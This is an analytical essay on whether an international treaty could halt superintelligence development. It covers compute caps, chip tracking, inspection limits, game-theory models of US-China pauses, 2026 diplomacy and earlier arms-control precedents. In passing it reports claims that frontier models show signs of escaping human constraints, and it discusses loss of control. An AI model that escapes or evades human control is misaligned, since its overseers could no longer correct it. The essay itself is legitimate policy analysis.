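If Lutnick had kept Mythos 5 off the market permanently, he might not have gained much time. If open models stay four to seven months behind at cyberattacks, anyone could download one with similar abilities by about January 2027. To prevent that by law, the United States would need help from the governments of countries whose developers publish such models, which would mean negotiating with China.

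## What would an international ban contain, and could anyone check it?

The most detailed draft of a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. They thought it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but accepted that no government was ready to. They also called most of its numbers guesses. The draft is useful mainly because it is specific enough for people to look for ways around it.

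### What the parties would give up

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first, only the American and Chinese governments would sit on it, and either could veto any decision. A technical body of inspectors and engineers would do the daily work. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

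The rules on training depend on how much compute a developer uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may do it without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

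The last rule matters because by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall published weights, but governments could still try to stop people from greatly improving those models.

People could keep using the models that existed when the agreement began, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine, but the limit would still be severe. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs so far have probably used more than 10²⁶.

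To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Within 120 days, each government would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility it had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could train minor models but would struggle to break the ban.

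Limits on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, research on spreading a training run over many sites, and research on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. They compare this ban to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person had discovered it. Separating banned research from permitted research would be harder in AI, because a method that improves a medical model may also improve a general-purpose one.

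### Outsiders, cheats and the end of the ban

States would have a reason to join, because those that stayed out would find it hard to get AI chips or the machines that make them, though they might still rent computing power in member states under supervision.

If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused government would have five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, the surrender of chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes, against anyone trying to build superintelligence. The other members would promise not to retaliate. These are the same threats as in MAIM, except that most of the world would have agreed to them beforehand.

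A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and afterwards it would still be subject to protective actions. A government that wanted to race for superintelligence would therefore gain little by withdrawing, and would probably cheat instead.

The ban would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have solved relevant problems reliably for years and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global supervision. They think this could take decades. The American and Chinese governments would both have to approve any change to the rules, so either could keep the ban in place after the other had decided it was safe to lift.

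### The 2023 proposal

An earlier and much shorter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), sets the same limit. It would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to regulate those above 10²¹. It is stricter in one way, since it would forbid states to possess or use a system above the cap as well as to train one. But it relies on governments to report their own hardware and leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Most of what Scher and colleagues added two years later concerns how to check compliance.

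The two drafts set the same limit on compute, but that limit would have permitted more capable models in 2025 than in 2023 because training methods had become more efficient.

Other proposals would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares drafts, including four with a fixed cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One of the two at 10²⁷ is a later proposal that Miotti co-wrote. People who all want a ban disagree by a factor of a thousand, which shows how little anyone knows about where the danger starts. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

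### How quickly would a fixed cap weaken?

Suppose a model takes *C* FLOP to train today, and better methods divide this requirement by *g* every year. After *t* years, an equally good model takes *C*/*gᵗ* FLOP, so it fits under a cap of *K* FLOP once *t* reaches ln(*C*/*K*)/ln *g*.

If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴, *C*/*K* is 100. With the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found, *t* = ln 100/ln 6, or about 2.6 years. After that, a developer could match one of today's very large models without breaking the rule.

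Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a plausible range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The last column of the table shows when someone with 16 H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, could train such a model in one year.

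| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the model fits under the cap | Years until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The coalition could lower the cap to keep up, but at a sixfold gain it would have to lower it to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years, below the level at which the draft now requires any supervision.

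These calculations assume that a better method helps small training runs as much as large ones, which is probably too pessimistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that most progress so far has favoured large runs. In the extreme case, better methods would help only developers with enough compute to exploit them, and AI would eventually stop improving under a permanent cap. But the paper also warns that researchers under such a cap might focus on methods suited to small runs, as academics already do.

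*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that the most advanced models improved mainly because developers used more compute, by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied. The compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. If this pattern continues, a cap on compute would be fairly good at preventing an AI more capable than any before it, but poor at keeping existing capabilities out of reach.

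The difficulty of controlling a model after training is a strong argument for setting a cap before anyone trains a dangerous one. Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a handful can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, so a government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that no copies remained. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods.

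### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten divide inspectors' work into three tasks: finding hidden chips, keeping new ones from disappearing, and making sure nobody misuses known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

Inspectors would do well to start with sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has found the facilities for only 15% of the total. It looked only for the largest and most visible sites, so a determined government should be able to find more.

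Satellites can help detect large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. The table lists these signs and the time each cluster would need to reach the draft's limit, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

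| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very hard to hide, even deliberately |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Unusual cooling equipment and heavy power use |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling equipment like that of many other buildings |
| 100 | 4 months | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Almost nothing |

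The draft therefore depends on finding clusters hundreds of times smaller than those that satellites can reliably spot. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the main limit in under two weeks.

The figure of 10,000 comes from one experiment with a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above ten megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, a tiny sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially if they combine images with electricity records and informants. But nobody in the experiment was trying to hide a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They favour controlling hardware to enforce a ban, so their doubts about this step carry some weight.

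If inspectors tracked every new chip, the search would get easier, because nobody could add to a hidden stock and AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. But if research made each chip six times as useful every year, 1,000 hidden H100s would be as useful after three years as 216,000 are today. Whether the hidden chips became obsolete before they became dangerous would therefore depend largely on the ban on research.

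### Watching new chips and known data centres

New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that is essential for producing the processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If a factory refused to admit inspectors, the coalition could try to cut off its supplies. China is developing its own supply chain, so Chinese factories would need inspectors too.

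At a declared data centre, inspectors could use cameras, power meters and measurements of network traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency already watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals on equipment and material. Data centre inspectors would have to tell whether chips were training a model or running a finished one. Current training methods move far more data between chips than running a model does, so operators could connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for ordinary use but too slow for practical large-scale training.

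A better solution would be a tamper-resistant mechanism in each chip that reports what kind of work the chip is doing without revealing secrets. Nobody has built one that a hostile state could not defeat. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that building one would take two to five years, and a year later they had seen no significant progress.

If the parties didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that inspectors can control known data centres partly because this option exists. It would work, but as Barnett points out, it would remove the economic benefit of running existing models, which is much of what makes the draft tolerable.

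Someone evading the ban could also split a training run among many small clusters, each legal on its own. Barnett suggests limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips people may keep, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each of these measures would affect more ordinary computing, and a skilled violator might still disguise the traffic.

### Policing research

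Research leaves even less evidence than training does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. It cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s without supervision.

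Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one, so somebody who wanted to push AI forward would eventually need a bigger cluster. A likely plan would be to invent a method in secret and then use it in a declared data centre, under cover of a permitted training run. Scher would have inspectors review the code for every permitted run and look for unfamiliar methods. These reviews wouldn't stop a government with a large secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem.

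Governments would have a manageable number of people to watch. Scher estimates that between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of researchers could help to advance the most capable AI. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could offer rewards and asylum to those who reported violations. An American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

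| Task | What inspectors could use now | What is still a design or needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Find hidden chips | Sales records, satellites, informants | Reliable ways to spot sites with fewer than 10,000 H100s |
| Track new chips | Factory inspections, shipping and sales records | An agreed system that follows every chip |
| Inspect data centres | Resident inspectors, cameras, power meters, switching chips off | Chips that securely report how their owners use them |
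| Detect forbidden training | Inspection of declared code and data | Proof that the declared code is what actually ran |
| Police research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying, signed statements | Dependable monitoring of research done by AI |

Most of the methods in the middle column depend on declared sites or on people who know about the violation. Most of the methods that would work against a secretive and competent government are in the last column.

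Making the research illegal would probably reduce it greatly, since companies would stop paying for it and most researchers would obey. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a drop to 10% would cut the yearly gain from sixfold to about 1.2-fold, and the 10²⁴ cap would weaken as much in 26 years as it otherwise would in 2.6. Both the guess and the assumption of proportionality are shaky, but they show why a lasting ban has to cover research.

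AI systems that do research could undo much of this benefit. A secret project now needs human experts, and any of them might reveal it. If an AI could replace them, the project would need only chips. The MIRI draft assumes that the models available when the ban begins can't do much to develop better ones. That assumption was plausible when it was made in August 2025. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones.

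### How long would two rivals keep to a pause?

Even a government that could cheat might decide against it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, presents a mathematical model of when two rival countries would both prefer to comply with an agreement. In the model, the follower is six months behind the leader. Both countries stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

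If the follower secretly starts again on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. It can't do so in six, because 81% of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and there is less left to learn as it gets closer. If it waits a year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The leader has to discover the cheating within that time for its response to help.

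Gan gives each outcome a value, which is the same for both countries:

- Both pause: 2.5
- One cheats and the other doesn't respond in time: 3.2 for the cheat and 0.6 for the other
- Both race: 1.0

If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it starts again too, and the cheat gets only 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, cheating is worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) on average. This is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement if *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

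Monitoring has to provide that 32% chance of detection before the follower catches up. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the follower needs *w* months to catch up, their chance of discovering it in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). This reaches 32% when *mw* is about 0.383. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, the agreement works only while *w* is at least about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops to that level after 18.9 months.

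| Assumptions | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader takes two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Each row changes only one thing from the basic case. Matched safety research helps because, Gan assumes, it would cut the chance of a catastrophe during a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. In the case with cheaper monitoring, month 31.8 is when the model stops applying, not when the agreement breaks down, because from then on the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

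These dates are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values given to survival and control, on which the results depend. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the time available to catch a cheating leader stays at 12 months, and that monitoring costs only money. It also treats overtaking a paused rival as a victory, although in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. In another version, where a race would bring an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader's threat to restart is believable only after about six months of safety research, and both countries would cooperate only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

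A 32% chance of detection is also a very weak standard for a ban on superintelligence. Governments would lose by cheating on average, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, *m* would have to be ln(10)/12, or 0.19 a month. Monitoring would then cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

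The model's most useful result, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that if chips keep accumulating during a pause, each side could break out faster every month, even if neither side's AI improves. The MIRI draft addresses this by letting its Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world produces. If the follower's computing power stopped growing, its catch-up time in Gan's model would start at more than 12 months and would not shrink during the pause, unless the follower secretly found better methods.

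### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections would be enough. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

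Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept about the other side, rather than a technical calculation. Inspections also gave foreigners a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about other things, including how the inspections would work, and the talks did not produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors.

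The MIRI draft would allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. Whether that is enough depends on how far spies can narrow the search beforehand. Suppose the spies supply a list of equally suspicious sites, one of which is a secret data centre, and inspectors would always recognise it if they visited. The table shows how long the list could be for the inspections to be enough.

| Inspections a year | Longest list for a 32% chance of finding the site | Longest list for a 90% chance |
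|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 22 | 7 |
| 20 | 62 | 22 |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres using more than 0.1 megawatts, about as much as 100 H100s use. Even with 20 inspections, spies would first have to narrow the possible sites in a country to a few dozen.

Another weakness of the draft is that its Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused state no right to refuse, but no government has ever requested a surprise inspection under it. American and Chinese intelligence services could still investigate on their own, and a veto would look suspicious. But the other side would then have to decide how to respond without knowing what was inside the suspected site.

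Daley argues that better technology won't necessarily make a ban easier to verify. Software that can extract more from a data centre's records is better at detecting cheating, but it also reveals more commercial and military secrets, so the owner will want to hand over less. He considers a more modest deal in which each side would announce its large training runs and let the other monitor them. That would reduce the danger of a surprise, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

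Governments could also ban only what they can detect from outside, as they did in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. For AI, that would mean banning training runs in very large data centres. Such a ban would be much easier to check, but it would cover less each year as developers learned to train equally capable models in smaller data centres.

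## Would rival states agree to stop, and how have earlier bans fared?

Inspectors are useful only to governments that would rather stop than race. Whether the United States and China would prefer to stop depends on what each expects to gain by winning and how likely each thinks the winner is to lose control of its own AI.

### A game between two states

Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 7. A state that races alone is sure to win and gets 10, while the other gets 2. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects (10 + 2)/2 = 6.

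These payoffs hold only if the winner can control what it builds. Let *p* be the probability that it can't, in which case both states get 0. Each state's expected payoff from any race is then 1 − *p* times what it was before.

| What the two states do | Payoffs if *p* = 0 | Payoffs if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 |
| One races and the other stops | 10 for the racer, 2 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
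| Both race | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |

If *p* is 0, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 7 if the other stops, and 6 instead of 2 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 6, though each would have got 7 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to stop doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise. Gan's model of a pause has the same structure, which is why his agreement depends heavily on catching cheats in time.

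If *p* is 0.5, a state that races against one that has stopped gets 5, which is less than the 7 it would get by stopping too. But if it expects the other to race, it still does better by racing, which gets it 3, than by stopping, which gets it 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each state will stop if it is confident enough that the other will, and will race otherwise.

The game changes from one type to the other where 10(1 − *p*) = 7, or *p* = 30%. That threshold depends on the invented payoffs. If leaders valued victory at 20 instead of 10, it would rise to 65%. If they valued victory at 10 but considered catastrophe far worse than losing, at −20 instead of 0, it would fall to 10%. In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at about 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the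 Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Two leaders who both accepted his estimate could still disagree about whether to race, because they might value victory and catastrophe differently.

Fear also reduces how much the two sides need to trust each other. Let *q* be a state's estimate of the chance that the other will stop. With *p* = 0.5, stopping yields 7*q* + 1(1 − *q*) on average and racing yields 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so stopping is better if *q* is above 50%. The table gives this threshold for other values of *p*.

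| Chance that the winner loses control | How confident a state must be that the other will stop |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | No level of confidence is enough |
| 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 6% |

So a ban could work with fairly poor inspections if both governments are frightened. If both are confident, it would need inspections good enough to make cheating pointless. And if one government thinks *p* is 0.5 while the other thinks it is 0, the second will race regardless, and the first will foresee this and race too.

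The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competition leads to less caution. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker, when companies, armies and voters all influence what a government does.

### What the two governments did in 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published a letter calling on the United States and China to agree to a "speed limit" for AI development. He thought they should at least agree not to use AI to make biological weapons. Sam Altman asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown, and suggested that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal. Amodei and Altman also said they were slowing down at their own companies, though Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

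Neither government welcomed the idea. On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering".

U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York that month, the first time the two countries had done so within their regular trade negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. When Xi visited Washington on September 24 and 25, he and Trump agreed to set up a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it covers AI in general. ChinaTechNews'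 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would happen "by November 2026" and China's State Council as saying "in November 2026".

It is unclear whether that round took place on time. When a reporter asked for the date on October 8, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department. On November 24, the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as set for that month.

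The planned agenda was modest. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations to list three likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a country must report and how quickly, and how to involve other countries. In a speech on November 10, Bessent added the assessment of advanced models before companies deploy them, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

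Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump came out against any worldwide rules that might restrict the technology or hold it back, while Xi wanted the two countries to work together on security risks and keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported that, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

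None of these agreements limits what either country may build. The dialogue could still matter, because a government's choice in the game above depends on what it believes about the danger and about the other side. If the countries told each other about incidents like the one in AISI's test, both might take loss of control more seriously, and each would know that the other had seen the same evidence.

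### Do the leaders think the winner would lose too?

Trump's public statements fit the prisoner's dilemma, since he treats winning as the goal and rarely suggests that the winner might be in danger. In Shenzhen he acknowledged that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management, but that is a weaker claim than saying nobody could control it.

The evidence from China is mixed. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*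 (November 2026). The essay appeared only about two months after the foreign ministry's complaint about fear-mongering. It suggests that Chinese officials can now discuss extinction openly, but that falls far short of a decision to give up a technology.

Calls for caution are also weak evidence that either side is afraid, since a selfish government might make them too. A country that is behind benefits if the leader slows down, so China would have reason to call for caution even if it were not afraid. The leader benefits if everyone stops where they are. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that he saw Amodei's letter as an attempt to keep a vanishing lead. The letter also recommended that the United States not sell advanced chips to China, which made that reading easier to believe.

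Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. A government that feared its own AI would restrain its companies even before its rival did, or at least accept inspections that revealed some of its secrets. The slowdowns that Amodei and Altman announced are closer to this than anything either government has done, though outsiders can't easily tell how much their companies slowed.

Most analysts who commented on the September summit expected no agreement to slow down. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA thought that any agreement was "a long way" off because the two countries had no shared view of what governments should do, which models to test or how to test them. George Chen of The Asia Group, another advisory firm, thought that Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and would not let the United States set the pace. Sarah Kreps of Cornell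 University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also said that AI is valuable for global competition.

Negotiators can work on Triolo's objection, and the November agenda was a start. Chen's and Kreps's objections are harder to overcome because they concern what the leaders want. Even so, Chen expected the two sides to discuss how to keep terrorists and criminals from using AI to attack banks or critical infrastructure. Neither government gives up anything in the race by preventing such attacks. Julian Gewirtz and Sheehan made a similar point before the summit in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), writing that the countries "aren't ready to slow down" but have plenty to talk about.

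People who watch the two governments closely made these judgements about the near future, and events up to early December support them. They are much less useful for predicting what would happen after a frightening accident.

### Five earlier attempts

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American delegate to the United Nations, presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. The authority would have inspectors everywhere, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it would not give up its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet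 Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb throughout the talks, and tested one in August 1949.

Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. A halt today would raise the same problem, since it would leave China some months behind the United States, and China would have to trust the Americans not to use that lead.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was a less ambitious bargain. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2025 nine countries had them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North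 Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Several other members cheated. Inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and Libya admitted to one in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency has reported six countries to the UN Security Council for breaking their inspection agreements, out of more than 180 that had promised not to build a bomb. That is a good record for a treaty that restricts such powerful weapons. But the treaty let five countries keep their arsenals, and a ban on superintelligence couldn't make a similar exception for the countries most able to build it.

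The Biological Weapons Convention has forbidden its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and set up a secret weapons programme at about the time it signed. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise but had no proof until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the truth in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and worried that they would expose commercial secrets.

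The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the most worrying precedent for a ban on AI research. The Soviet Union broke a treaty on a vast scale for nearly two decades without anyone being able to prove it, even though the United States had publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were cheating too. They underestimated *q* in the game, and there were no inspectors to correct them.

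In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. They later tightened this into a phase-out that every country has joined. The protocol has eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

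People still cheated. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The system worked because CFCs stay in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. Even so, the violation took about six years to become public, which is far too long for a ban that a rival could break within months.

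**Human reproductive cloning.** After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning babies, but they never agreed on a global treaty. Nearly every government at the United Nations opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for medical research too, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned child but offered no proof. No cloned baby has been confirmed since, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

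It is hard to say how much of this is due to the law. Cloning in animals often ends in miscarriage or deformity, few people want a cloned child, and cloning people has no military use. A related case suggests that one determined scientist could evade the rules. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, and regulators learned of it only after the babies were born. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, which may have deterred others.

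### How AI compares

| Ban | What states or companies gave up | Could outsiders see a violation? | Was the harm clear? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A decisive weapon | Large plants and mines, with inspectors | Yes, after Hiroshima | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A decisive weapon, for most members | Often, where inspectors had access | Yes | Most complied, North Korea got the bomb |
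| Biological Weapons Convention | A weapon of doubtful military use | Hardly ever | Yes | Vast Soviet violation |
| Montreal Protocol | Little, once substitutes existed | Yes, by measuring the air | Yes, by the late 1980s | Nearly complete success |
| Reproductive cloning | Little | Rarely before a birth | Yes, for the child | No confirmed case |
| Halt to superintelligence | Possibly enormous wealth and power | Large data centres yes, research rarely | Disputed | No agreement |

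Five well-known cases are too few to give a success rate, and none closely matches AI development. They do suggest that a clear harm is not enough to make states agree to a ban and obey it. The dangers of atomic bombs and anthrax were clear, yet the Baruch Plan failed and the Soviet Union made anthrax weapons by the tonne. The two bans that worked best required their members to give up the least.

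The prospects for halting AI look poor on all three counts. Companies and governments expect AI to bring them a great deal of money and military power. Inspectors could find the largest training runs but would struggle to detect small clusters and research. And people still disagree about whether the harm is real. A halt would therefore be about as hard to agree on as the Baruch Plan and in some respects as hard to police as the Biological Weapons Convention.

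In one respect, the prospects for a ban are better for AI than they were for the atomic bomb. A government that built a bomb could be fairly sure of controlling it, so its *p* in the game was close to 0, and Stalin had good reason to want one whatever he thought of a world full of them. If leaders came to believe that superintelligence would probably escape its owner's control, they would have much less reason to want it than Stalin had to want a bomb. None of the five cases tests this, because the forbidden thing never seriously threatened to overthrow the government that made it.

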